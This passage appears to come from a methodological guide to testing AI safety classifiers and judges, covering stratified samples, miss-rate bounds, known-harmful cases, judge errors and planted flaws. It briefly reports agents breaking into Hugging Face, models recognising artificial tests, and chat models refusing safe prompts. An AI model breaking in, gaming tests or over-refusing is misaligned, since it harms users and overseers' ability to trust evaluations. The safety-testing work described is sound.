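There is good evidence for dividing the test set by format. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that a classifier specialised in written policies did well on a policy benchmark but failed on a benchmark of AI agents' behaviour, while one specialised in agents did best on the agent benchmark but was weaker on policies. Past failures, such as the corporate requests in Young's test, are another obvious basis for strata, but they include only what earlier tests happened to find.

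Many prompts fit several strata. Mo and colleagues put 5,776 of the 16,423 unsafe conversations in GuardZoo (35%) in more than one category of harm. A simple rule is to put each prompt in the first stratum on the list that fits. If weapons are listed before languages, a Welsh question about nerve agents goes under weapons, but the tester should still record that it was in Welsh.

Small changes to how a stratum is defined can change the result. *CHOIR* (2026), a study of car crashes, predicts a set of possible injury levels for each crash. With one threshold for everybody, the set contained the true level for 94.7% of baseline drivers, but for only 37.4% of people who had a seat belt or other restraint and didn't use it. A looser definition of that group, which added records with unclear or inapplicable restraint codes, would have raised the figure to 41.7%. A safety tester who defines a stratum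 too broadly will make a blind spot look less severe in the same way.

Poorly chosen strata can make an estimate less precise than using no strata at all. *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (2026) estimates the performance of computer programs from small samples. One way of forming strata gave wider margins of error than plain random sampling for about half of the programs, while other ways brought most margins below 10%. Strata help only if the quantity being measured differs between them, so a safety tester should form strata from properties that are likely to affect the classifier.

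### How many cases a stratum needs

If the true miss rate in a stratum is *p*, the probability that the classifier misses none of *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a result without misses, the tester can rule out any miss rate that would have made such a result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

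| Cases, with no misses | 95% upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

Several of the groups in Young's test had about ten prompts, so a classifier that caught all ten might still have been missing a quarter of such requests. A classifier that caught all 14 child-abuse conversations in a random fifth of GuardZoo's conversations could have a miss rate as high as 19%. For hate speech, the largest category, catching every conversation in a random fifth would lower that upper bound to 0.7%.

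Most public test sets are too small to divide into many strata. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size at 100 to 500 harmful prompts and cites evaluations that used as few as 40. At 59 cases per stratum, 500 prompts are enough for eight strata, and 40 aren't enough for one. Even an undivided set can give an imprecise estimate. In the paper's example, 75 of 150 attacks succeed, and the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

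A test that allows no misses needs the fewest cases, but it also fails many good classifiers. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1% easily meets a 5% limit, yet it has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59 cases. The tester can allow some misses and still keep the upper bound below 5% by using more cases:

| Misses allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 1% | Chance of passing if it is 2% |
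|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% | 70% |

The tester has to choose a row before the test. Someone who plans 59 cases, sees a miss and then adds another 34 has given the classifier two chances to pass, so the 95% figure no longer holds.

### Fifty strata at once

Fifty strata with 59 cases each need 2,950 prompts. A stratum with a true miss rate of 5% has almost a 5% chance of showing no misses, so a few strata may pass that shouldn't. If 20 of the fifty had that miss rate, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them passed.

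The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the fifty strata, which leaves 0.1% for each. Each stratum then needs 135 cases without a miss, because 0.95^135 is just under 0.001, and the whole test needs 6,750 prompts. The developer can then say with 95% confidence that every stratum on the list has a miss rate below 5%.

A developer who will release the classifier only if all fifty strata pass doesn't need the correction. If even one stratum is bad, the release can go ahead only if that stratum shows no misses, and the chance of that is below 5% however many other strata there are. The correction matters when some strata fail and the developer still wants to make claims about the ones that passed.

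Hardly any classifier could pass all fifty strata without a miss. One that missed only 0.1% of prompts in every stratum would have about a 5% chance of catching all 2,950 prompts. If each stratum instead had 181 prompts and allowed four misses, a classifier that missed 0.5% in every stratum would pass all fifty about 89% of the time, but the test would need 9,050 prompts.

The amount of work is therefore a serious objection to using many strata, though how serious depends on the test. A classifier can read 6,750 fixed prompts quickly, and most of the work is in writing and labelling them. Automated attacks require much more computation. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG, a well-known attack program, needs 256,000 forward passes (runs of the model over a text) for each prompt at its default settings. For 6,750 prompts, that would be about 1.7 billion. Beyer and colleagues suggest that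 new datasets include a small fixed subset for quick experiments, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims. A tester could do the same with strata, provided that nobody treats the quick result as a pass.

With many strata, some will also look like blind spots by chance, as in the earlier example of 1,000 regions. Suppose a classifier's true miss rate is 2% in each of fifty strata, and each stratum has 59 test cases. There is a 79% chance that at least one stratum will have four or more misses, an apparent miss rate of about 7% or higher.

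The tester can handle this by collecting new prompts for every stratum with at least four misses and testing it again. In this example, the tester would retest about 1.5 strata unnecessarily, which adds little work. A stratum with a true miss rate of 20% would almost certainly have at least four misses and be retested. At a true rate of 10%, the chance of a retest is 85%.

*Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) gives some idea of how much of a detailed breakdown can be noise. It compares the "defense rates" of 12 language models across minority groups, in English and Portuguese, with a 95% interval for each pair of model and group. In about a third of the pairs, the interval included the model's own average, so the data couldn't show that the group was treated differently. Chance alone would put the average outside the interval in only about 5% of pairs, so most of the differences in the other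 two thirds are probably real.

### Prompts that are nearly copies

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Test writers often produce prompts from a template by changing a name, a city or a chemical, and a classifier that catches one version will probably catch the others. The within-template correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results are. It is 0 if prompts from the same template are no more alike in their results than any other prompts, and 1 if they always give the same result. For *n* prompts with *m* from each template,

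effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With 300 prompts from 30 templates and a correlation of 0.5, the effective size is 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55. If the classifier misses none, a tester who treats the 300 as independent will report an upper bound of 1%. The bound for 55 is 5.3%, which doesn't even meet the 5% limit. (The formula is exact for the uncertainty of an average and only approximate for this bound.)

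Writing more prompts from the same templates hardly helps. If the tester wrote 3,000 prompts from the 30 templates, they would be equivalent to about 59 independent prompts, and writing even more could never raise that number above 60. Adding another 30 templates with ten prompts each to the original set would double its equivalent number of independent prompts to 109.

A test without misses can't be used to estimate the correlation, because all its results are the same. The tester has to take a value from earlier tests or cautiously assume that each template counts once. Thirty cases without a miss give an upper bound of 9.5% on the miss rate.

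The problem affects well-known test sets. *S-Eval* (2024) notes that AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful questions, contains duplicates. Beyer and colleagues describe its prompts as highly repetitive and think this lack of diversity can lead to blind spots. Prompt writers can at least record where each prompt came from. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, which required its suppliers to hand over any template they used to build prompts. A tester can use that record to count the templates.

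### Dividing a fixed number of prompts

A developer who can afford 2,000 prompts has to decide how to divide them. Proportional allocation gives each stratum its share of the harmful requests. Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the most precise overall estimate by making the number of cases in stratum *h* proportional to

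*W*ₕ × √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)),

where *W*ₕ is the stratum's share of harmful requests and *p*ₕ is its miss rate. It favours strata that are large or have unpredictable results.

Suppose that retraining has reduced the miss rate for Welsh from 100% to 50%, and that the developer uses three strata:

| | Share of requests | True miss rate | Proportional | Neyman | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 1% | 1,600 | 1,307 | 667 |
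| Other major languages | 19% | 4% | 380 | 611 | 667 |
| Welsh | 1% | 50% | 20 | 82 | 666 |
| Margin of error, overall miss rate | | | ±0.58 points | ±0.53 points | ±0.67 points |
| Margin of error, Welsh miss rate | | | ±22 points | ±11 points | ±3.8 points |

Equal allocation makes the overall estimate only slightly less precise than the other two methods do, and it makes the Welsh estimate much more precise. It is clearly the best of the three for finding blind spots.

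Neyman allocation also depends on knowing the miss rates in advance, so it gives a blind spot extra prompts only when the developer already knows about it. If the developer assumed a miss rate of 2% for Welsh, the formula would assign Welsh 24 prompts instead of 82. If the developer expected no misses, the formula would assign none.

Researchers in other fields choose equal allocation for similar reasons. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) sampled 480 street locations from eight districts and three predicted classes, with 20 in each of the 24 strata. One class made up only about 5% of all locations, so a proportional sample would have included about 24 from it, or three per district.

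A safety developer doesn't have to follow any of the three methods exactly. It makes sense to give every stratum the minimum number of cases its limit requires, then put the remaining prompts where a miss would do the most harm.

### Getting the overall figure back

Equal allocation distorts the raw pass rate. In the example with three languages, a third of the prompts are in Welsh, and the classifier would catch only about 82% of the whole set. The tester can estimate the overall rate with the weighted average introduced earlier, weighting each stratum by its share of harmful requests. This gives 0.80 × 99% + 0.19 × 96% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 98%.

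The standard error of the estimated miss rate, from which the tester calculates the margin of error, is

SE = √( Σ *W*ₕ² × *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / *n*ₕ ),

where *n*ₕ is the number of cases in the stratum and *p*ₕ is now the observed miss rate. *SkillScope* (2026) uses this formula with two strata, in an audit of add-on skills for AI agents. It cautions that the resulting interval covers sampling error but not the subjectivity of the reviewers. The same goes for a judge who mislabels prompts in a safety test.

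The formula fails in a stratum without misses. An observed miss rate of zero makes that stratum's term zero, so the stratum adds no uncertainty to the estimate even if it has only 20 prompts. Bootstrapping, another common method, has the same problem. It estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the existing results, so if the classifier caught all 20 prompts, it will have caught every prompt in every new sample. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark report on a guardrail, draws 10,000 such samples within each combination of source and label, which keeps rare groups from dropping out of the samples. It also marks any dataset with fewer than 200 rows as small. Both practices are good, but a stratum without misses still needs the bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

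The weights, which are each language's share of harmful requests, are harder to get right than the formula. A developer can't estimate them reliably from flagged traffic alone, because if the classifier misses every harmful request in Welsh, Welsh gets a weight of zero. Someone also has to label a random sample of unflagged traffic, which is slow because harmful requests are rare.

A tester without reliable weights for the strata can report their unweighted average alongside the pooled score. Mo and colleagues do this for their scores on naming the correct category of harm. On the two datasets they held out of training, Llama Guard 3 8B has a pooled score of 46.4 but averages 28.9 when every category counts equally. On familiar sources, the scores are 70.4 and 68.8. The wider gap on new sources suggests that the model does worse in rare categories, although some categories may have almost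 no examples in those datasets.

### Small strata and partial pooling

Some strata will stay small because prompts are hard to find or few people can write them. Partial pooling makes their estimates less erratic by combining each stratum's own result with the average of the others. The simplest version adds imaginary cases to every stratum. If the average miss rate is 2%, the tester might add 50 imaginary prompts with one miss:

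pooled miss rate = (misses + 1) / (cases + 50).

A stratum with one miss in ten cases has a raw miss rate of 10%. Adding 50 imaginary prompts, one of them a miss, gives a pooled estimate of 2/60, or 3.3%, which is probably closer to the true rate if the stratum resembles the others. The imaginary prompts make little difference in a stratum with 500 cases.

But a blind spot differs from the other regions. The classifier missed all 20 Welsh prompts in the running example, yet the pooled estimate of its miss rate on them is 21/70, or 30%, instead of 100%. If there were only five Welsh prompts and it missed them all, the estimate would be 11%. Pooling makes a blind spot look more ordinary when the tester has fewer cases from it.

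Pooling can also make a stratum seem to pass. Twenty cases without a miss give an upper bound of 13.9% on the miss rate. Adding the 50 imaginary prompts lowers the bound to 4.2%, below the 5% limit. Most of the evidence for that pass comes from assuming that the stratum is like the others, which the test was supposed to check.

Statisticians usually estimate from the data how strongly to pool, using mixed models. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces a report that recommends explicit statistical models for benchmark results. According to the abstract, NIST applied mixed models to 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that they estimated accuracy correctly and quantified uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression. Mixed models pool less when the strata differ widely, but one extreme stratum among fifty ordinary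 ones may not reduce the pooling much. Pooled estimates are useful for deciding which strata to test further, but the tester should use only a stratum's own cases to decide whether it passes. The tester should publish the raw counts either way.

### Blind spots that cut across the strata

Stratifying can also hide a blind spot by spreading it across strata, so that no single result reveals it. Suppose the developer had divided the original 2,000 prompts into 12 topics of about 167 prompts each, and the 20 Welsh prompts were spread evenly among them. The 40 misses could then fall three to a topic in eight topics and four to a topic in the other four. Every topic would have a miss rate of 1.8% or 2.4%, so none would stand out.

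The misses depend on the prompts' language, so adding more topics wouldn't help. The tester should therefore record several properties of each prompt, including some that don't define the strata, and count the misses by each property after the test. If a gap found this way also appears with new prompts, the next test should include a stratum for that property.

The method's most serious limit is that if nobody recorded the property that defines a blind spot, the blind spot will be spread across the strata, however many cases each stratum has.

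### What current guidance says about results by category

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report how well their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, broken down by biological risk category, along with the false positive rate on harmless prompts. It also recommends a separate assessment for each major way a developer offers the model, since the safeguards may differ. The report covers only biological misuse and has not been formally peer reviewed.

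AILuminate already reports results by category, though it tests whole chat systems instead of separate classifiers. Its official test set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards. The prompts for each hazard are divided between naive users, who ask outright, and knowledgeable users, who add a simple excuse such as claiming to be a safety researcher. A system gets one overall grade and a grade for each hazard.

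The hazard grades are essential because the overall grade can miss violations concentrated in one hazard. The top grade, "Excellent", allows at most 0.1% of answers to break the rules, which is 12 answers out of 12,000. If all 12 concerned the same hazard, they would be 1.2% of its 1,000 answers. But 1,000 prompts are too few to establish a rate of 0.1% for a single hazard. Even with no violations, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 0.3%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 2,995 prompts without a violation.

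The lower grades are relative to a reference based on the two best-scoring small open models and calculated separately for each hazard. If the reference broke the rules in 10% of its answers on some hazard, a system that also did so in 10% would be graded "Good". Anyone who reads only the grades can therefore miss a weakness that the reference shares. Ghosh and colleagues consider errors by the automatic judge the largest source of uncertainty. They say that future versions may also group results by type of user and jailbreaking technique.

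The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises a five-step process: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether all this is enough. The summary doesn't mention results by category, but the first step allows for them because developers are supposed to turn each rule in their policies into a requirement. A developer who writes one requirement for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons will need separate evidence for each.

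In the US, NIST's draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) states that safeguards are often brittle and that methods for evaluating them are at an early stage. A later draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, has a section on analysing and reporting results, but the draft is about automated benchmarks of language models and agents.

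*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. It explicitly excludes safeguard and red-team testing, but two of its recommendations also apply to classifiers. It recommends that evaluators measure the sub-components of a quantity separately, or at least without confusing them with the whole, and that they use a power analysis to check whether a test has enough items. A developer who followed both recommendations for a safety classifier would have something close to a stratified test.

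## Test cases already known to be harmful

A laboratory that tests blood samples for a virus usually includes one sample known to contain it, called a positive control. If the control comes back negative, something is wrong with the test, and the laboratory can't trust the patients' negative results.

A known-positive case is an input whose harmfulness someone has established independently of the safety classifier and of any automatic judge in the test. Suppose a red team sends 59 Welsh prompts to a chatbot and the judge records no misses. That result would suggest a miss rate below 5% in Welsh, but the judge would also record no misses if it couldn't read Welsh, or if the program that collects the results had dropped the Welsh answers. Known-positive cases in Welsh can rule out both of these explanations.

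### What known cases can check

The simplest use of known harmful cases is to check the classifier where the tester suspects a blind spot. A few cases are enough to confirm a severe gap. If the classifier caught 95% of harmful Welsh prompts, for example, it would have about a 1 in 3 million chance of missing five out of five. Ruling out a gap takes as many cases as testing any other stratum.

Testers can also use known cases to check the judge and the logging around it. They add unmarked harmful answers to the material the judge reads, then look for each one in the final report. This checks every step, including the program that turns the judge's replies into labels. If that program counts an unreadable reply as "safe", some of the known cases will be missing from the report. If the system loses one harmful answer in twenty, there is a 36% chance that a test with 20 known cases will lose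 none of them, and a 5% chance with 59. Testers should include known cases in every region they plan to report on, because a judge that is reliable in English may be unreliable in Welsh.

A developer can check a red team in a similar way, by giving it a classifier with a known flaw. If the team doesn't find that flaw, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none. The developer in the running example could use the old version of its classifier, which missed every Welsh prompt.

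OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company uses recorded incidents and simulated attacks to test the monitors that watch its AI agents for unauthorised behaviour. In one test, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company replayed activity from its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to see whether the new monitors would raise an alert.

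### Establishing that a case is harmful

The label that marks a test case as harmful has to come from a source other than the models under test. For example, Mo and colleagues used three commercial language models to label GuardZoo conversations, so conversations labeled this way can't serve as known harmful cases for testing a judge that runs on one of those models.

People therefore have to do most of the labelling, and for subjects such as pathogens or financial fraud they need to be specialists. They should also work without seeing the automatic verdicts, which could influence them. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making speech and audio models safer, the annotators who checked the automatic judge didn't know its verdict, which model had produced an answer or which defence was in use.

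Several people should label each case, since one person's label may be a mistake or a personal opinion. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of safety questions, labels disputed answers separately and excludes them from its error rates, which makes the remaining labels more trustworthy. Someone still has to compare the cases with the developer's written policy.

Confirmed past incidents are harder to dispute because somebody has investigated them. But there are few of them, and one incident may produce hundreds of similar prompts. Those prompts should together count as one template when calculating uncertainty.

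In a minimal pair, one small change turns an acceptable text into a harmful one. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about stopping a program, but "How do I kill a person?" is harmful. A classifier that flags both questions is probably reacting to the word "kill", while one that flags neither has missed the harmful request.

Pairs of harmful and acceptable texts are most informative when the tester counts the pairs in which the classifier labels both texts correctly. Suppose a classifier tested on 100 pairs flags 90 of the harmful texts and 60 of the acceptable ones. Its recall is 90%, but it lets through only 40 acceptable texts, so it got at most 40 pairs right.

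### Functional tests for hate speech

A functional test, a method from software engineering, checks whether a program gives the required output for chosen inputs, without examining how the program works inside. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied this method to hate speech classifiers in *HateCheck*. They drew up 59 candidate abilities to test, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, and kept 29. Eighteen of the resulting tests contain distinct forms of hate, such as threats or slurs. The other 11 contain harmless texts, each minimally changed from a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" in place of "I hate immigrants".

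The researchers wrote 3,901 short texts, most of them from 460 templates with a slot for the name of a group or a slur. Five of ten trained annotators checked each text's label. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.93, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On 22 texts, fewer than four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed those texts and all others made from the same templates, which left 3,728.

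They then tested four classifiers, including Perspective, a widely used commercial one from Google's Jigsaw. Perspective labelled 89.5% of the hateful texts correctly, but the results varied greatly between tests:

| Test | Correct label | Cases | Perspective correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Hateful | 133 | 100% |
| Implicit insults | Hateful | 140 | 85% |
| Altered spellings (five tests) | Hateful | 760 | about 76% |
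| Slurs | Hateful | 144 | 66% |
| Criticism that quotes hate speech | Not hateful | 173 | 16% |
| Hateful phrases turned around by "no" or "not" | Not hateful | 133 | 4% |

Texts with altered spellings made up 30% of the hateful texts but, by these figures, about two thirds of those Perspective missed. Perspective also flagged most of the harmless texts that quoted hate speech to condemn it, so it would have penalised people for objecting to abuse. These results date from December 2020 and don't describe the current product.

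The templates also allowed a direct comparison between groups, because the sentences differed only in the group they named. One research classifier, built on BERT, labelled 34.9% of 421 texts correctly when they named women, but between 69.1% and 73.9% when they named any of six other groups. These figures combine hateful and harmless texts, so they aren't recall. The classifier's average F1 score of 70.8 on ordinary test data did not reveal this gap.

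Near-copies are a problem here too. Many of the tests have 140 texts, apparently made by filling in 20 templates for each of seven groups. If results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the 140 texts provide about as much information as 35 independent ones.

The tests can't simply be translated either. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. According to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), native-speaking experts wrote Multilingual HateCheck's 36,582 cases by hand. A developer who wants known-positive cases in Welsh will probably need Welsh speakers to write them.

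### Harmful prompts with harmless counterparts

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used a similar design in *XSTest* for chat models, which answer or refuse instead of assigning a label. They wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, in ten types, and made minimal edits to these to create 200 unsafe counterparts. They don't call these functional tests in the strict sense, because they didn't specify exactly what a model should answer.

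Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It did worst on prompts that used violent words in a safe setting, such as building a weapon in a video game, and fully refused 24 of those 25 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts and all but one of the unsafe ones. A Mistral model without safety instructions would have had the best score on a test with only safe prompts, because it refused almost none of them, but it also complied with the most unsafe prompts.

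A test that contains only harmful prompts has the reverse problem. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, combined five public prompt sets, removed prompts with overlapping meanings and kept 417 harmful ones in ten categories. They matched each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. The results for four of the six classifiers they tested on these prompts were:

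| Classifier | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI's o3, used as a classifier | 99% | 14% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |

PromptGuard flagged all the harmful prompts and all their harmless counterparts, so it is useless for this task. A test with only the harmful prompts would have given it a perfect score. Its developers trained it to detect jailbreaks and injected instructions, not harmful topics, so it may be the wrong tool.

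The harmless counterparts share a topic with the harmful prompts but aren't minimal edits of them, and some of their labels are debatable. For example, Xin and colleagues count a request for instructions for remotely accessing a cash machine as harmless, but a developer might well want a classifier to flag it. The set is also small for finding differences between categories. It has about 42 harmful prompts per category on average, so a classifier that misses none of them in a category could still have a true miss rate of 6.9% there.

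### When the judge has the same weakness

Fixed prompts with trusted labels don't need a judge to decide which were harmful, but new material produced during a test does, such as machine-written prompts or a chatbot's answers. A judge hides a blind spot when it tends to make the same mistakes as the classifier, not whenever it makes mistakes.

Suppose a test produces 100 harmful answers in Welsh, and an output classifier misses 40 of them. The tester doesn't know that all 100 are harmful and relies on a judge that never flags harmless answers but misses some harmful ones.

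| Judge's errors | Answers it calls harmful | Recorded misses | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 30, unrelated to the classifier's errors | 70 | 28 | 40% |
| Misses 30, all among the classifier's 40 | 70 | 10 | 14% |
| Misses the same 40 as the classifier | 60 | 0 | 0% |

In the first row, the judge overlooks almost a third of the harmful answers, but the measured miss rate is still correct because the judge's errors reduce the recorded misses and the recorded total of harmful answers by the same proportion. In the last row, the results don't show the blind spot at all. If the tester included the 100 answers as cases already known to be harmful, the classifier's measured miss rate would be 40% in every row, and the results would also show the judge's errors.

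A judge and the classifier it tests can share errors in practice because the same models often do both jobs. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four models as judges, two of which, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are also popular classifiers. If a developer uses one model in both roles, on the same text and with the same settings, the test will never record a miss, because the judge will label as safe any text the classifier labeled as safe.

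The four judges labelled 100 answers, half of which a majority of three annotators had considered harmful. Eiras and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the answers in other styles, including as stories, and had a person label them again. The new labels matched the old ones in at least 99% of cases.

| Judge | Harmful answers missed | Missed when told as stories | Harmless answers wrongly flagged |
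|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% |
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 36% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% |

With only 50 harmful answers, each is worth two percentage points, so Llama Guard's small improvement means little. WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6, but the increase for HarmBench's judge, from 6 to 18, is harder to attribute to chance. A tester who relied on that judge would greatly undercount failures on stories.

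Judges' errors also vary by topic. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that language models are generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better with explicit harm such as violence. If classifiers also struggle with calm, professional language, a judge's errors could hide a classifier's blind spot in financial advice.

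In some studies, most of the judges' errors were false alarms. The judge in *SARSteer* missed 3 of 186 harmful answers (1.6%) and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones (13.7%). In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents with memory, a person checked 855 pairs of answers. The judge's recall was between 0.95 and 1.00, but its precision was between 0.50 and 0.69. Both papers conclude that their reported failure rates are upper bounds. That is reasonable for the overall rates, but not for every region. If *SARSteer*'s three misses all came from a region with five harmful answers, the judge missed 60% of the harmful answers there.

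Some false alarms come from answers that sound compliant but contain nothing useful. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested a judge on such answers, and the judge gave them an average harmfulness score of 0.961 out of 1, even though its instructions said to treat them as harmless. According to Business Standard, a paper that Anthropic published on November 13, 2026, says a judge may also make the opposite error, rating an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even if harmful information follows.

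*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most pessimistic results. It collected human labels for 6,642 answers to attacks and found that four judges were on average only slightly better than chance. But the researchers labelled only answers that an earlier judge had called harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the four judges would probably do better on everything the attacks produced. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the answers harmful, about 22%. (The text gives 78%, apparently because the two percentages were swapped.)

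Because of how its sample was chosen, the audit also can't show which harmful answers the earlier judge called safe. The researchers had a good reason for their choice, since attacks mostly fail and people would have spent nearly all their time reading refusals. But anyone looking for blind spots needs to know about those missed answers. A person can recheck the answers that a judge flags and remove the false alarms, whereas a harmful answer that the judge passes usually gets no second look. A tester should therefore have people read a random sample of the passed answers from each region and add known-positive cases, which take much less reading.

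### Planting flaws to test the testers

Developers can also use known flaws to estimate how many others a red team has missed. Software engineers call this error seeding. The developer plants some flaws, has the team search, and assumes the team finds the same share of real flaws as of planted ones.

Suppose the developer plants 40 flaws in a test copy of the classifier. The team finds 30 of them, or 75%, along with 12 flaws that nobody planted. If those 12 are also 75% of the total, then

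estimated unplanted flaws = 12 × 40 / 30 = 16,

and 4 of them are still unfound. (A related method compares the findings of two independent teams and needs no planted flaws.)

One way to plant a flaw is to add a rule that makes the copy accept every harmful input in some region. Another is to retrain the copy without examples from that region. The copy has to stay out of service, and the team mustn't know which flaws are planted.

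The estimate is too low if planted flaws are easier to find, and they probably are. A rule creates a region where the classifier misses everything, so one prompt is enough to reveal it. In a real blind spot the classifier may still catch half of the harmful inputs. The developer will also tend to plant flaws in regions that come to mind easily, and the red team will think of the same ones. The table shows how the answer changes if the team finds a smaller share of the real flaws:

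| Share of real flaws found | Real flaws in total | Still unfound |
|---|---|---|
| 75%, the same as for planted flaws | 16 | 4 |
| 50% | 24 | 12 |
| 30% | 40 | 28 |

The test result is the same in every row, with 30 planted flaws and 12 others found, so the developer cannot tell from it which row is correct. Some real flaws may be in regions that nobody on the team would think of, and no number of planted flaws can account for those.

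Chance adds further uncertainty. If the team finds 30 of 40, the 95% interval for its success rate is about 59% to 87%, so chance alone could put the estimate between 14 and 20. The developer also needs a rule for what counts as one flaw. If the team reports each of its 12 flaws as two narrower ones, the estimate doubles to 32.

Given these problems, the share of planted flaws found is more useful than the estimated total. If a team finds only 10 of 40 fairly obvious planted flaws, its failure to find other flaws is weak evidence that none exist. Finding all 40 means only that the team has passed a minimum test, even though the formula would then estimate that no flaws remain unfound. Flaws from earlier versions of the classifier are better to plant than invented ones, because they arose naturally and somebody once overlooked them.

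### How known cases lose their value

Cases already known to be harmful come from types of input that somebody has already identified. Röttger and colleagues note that a good result on one of their tests shows only that the classifier lacks a particular weakness, not that it is strong in general. They also left out subjects such as humour, where people disagree about what is hateful. Any set of known cases has this gap if its labels must be certain, because the harmful requests that people find hardest to judge are most likely to be excluded.

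Published cases can also leak into training data. The classifier may then recognise those prompts without being any better at detecting similar ones, as Young suspected of Qwen3Guard-8B. Judges can have the same problem. Eiras and colleagues took their 100 answers from a public dataset released before three of the four judges, and they acknowledge that some of those judges may have been trained on it or on similar data. If so, the judges' error rates on new material are higher than the table shows.

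When a test exposes a gap in a classifier, developers often deliberately train it on the cases it missed. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding training examples that resemble the failed ones. This is sensible, but the original test is then much weaker evidence that the gap has closed, as with Anthropic's retraining after the Fable 5 report.

Old cases remain useful as regression tests, which check that a new version hasn't brought back an old failure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that when the company identifies a type of failure in its language models, it often builds a fixed set of tasks and tracks the results across model generations. OpenAI notes that such tests become outdated, because newer models can recognise that a situation is artificial even if it seemed realistic to older ones. A classifier that only labels text may not have this problem, but it can still memorise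 the cases.

To check whether a repair has worked, the developer needs test cases that were held out of training. If the developer has 200 harmful Welsh prompts made from 20 templates, they should train on the prompts from ten templates and hold out the rest. Splitting the prompts at random would put near-copies in both halves, and the classifier could pass by recognising them. If the retrained classifier catches 99% of the training prompts but only 60% of the held-out ones, it has mostly learned the training templates, and Welsh is still a blind spot.

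Writing variants of old cases takes less work than finding new ones, but rewording can remove the harm, as it probably did in the human testers' prompts that Sharma and colleagues replayed. People should therefore label the variants again, as Eiras and colleagues did with their rewritten answers. Comparing results on the old and new versions can also reveal leakage. If the classifier catches 95% of the published prompts but only 60% of equally harmful rewordings, it was probably trained on the published ones, or else it depends too heavily on their exact wording, and in either case 95% is the wrong figure to report.

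Rotation means keeping a private stock of cases, using one batch for each new version and then moving that batch to the regression tests. A new batch may be harder or easier than the last, which makes results from different versions difficult to compare. Suppose the old classifier caught 90% of the first batch and the new one catches 85% of the second. If the old one catches only 75% of the second batch, the new classifier is better and its lower score reflects a harder batch. The developer should therefore run both versions on every new batch before anyone trains on it.

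## Searching for regions nobody listed

If nobody in the running example had recorded the language of each prompt, the developer would have had no stratum for Welsh and no known-positive cases in it. Testers can look for such a region without naming it first. They can group the errors in an existing test, have a program write varied new prompts, look for inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, or search real users' requests. Each approach depends on something chosen beforehand, such as a set of prompts or a grid, and misses regions outside that choice.

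### Grouping the errors in a test

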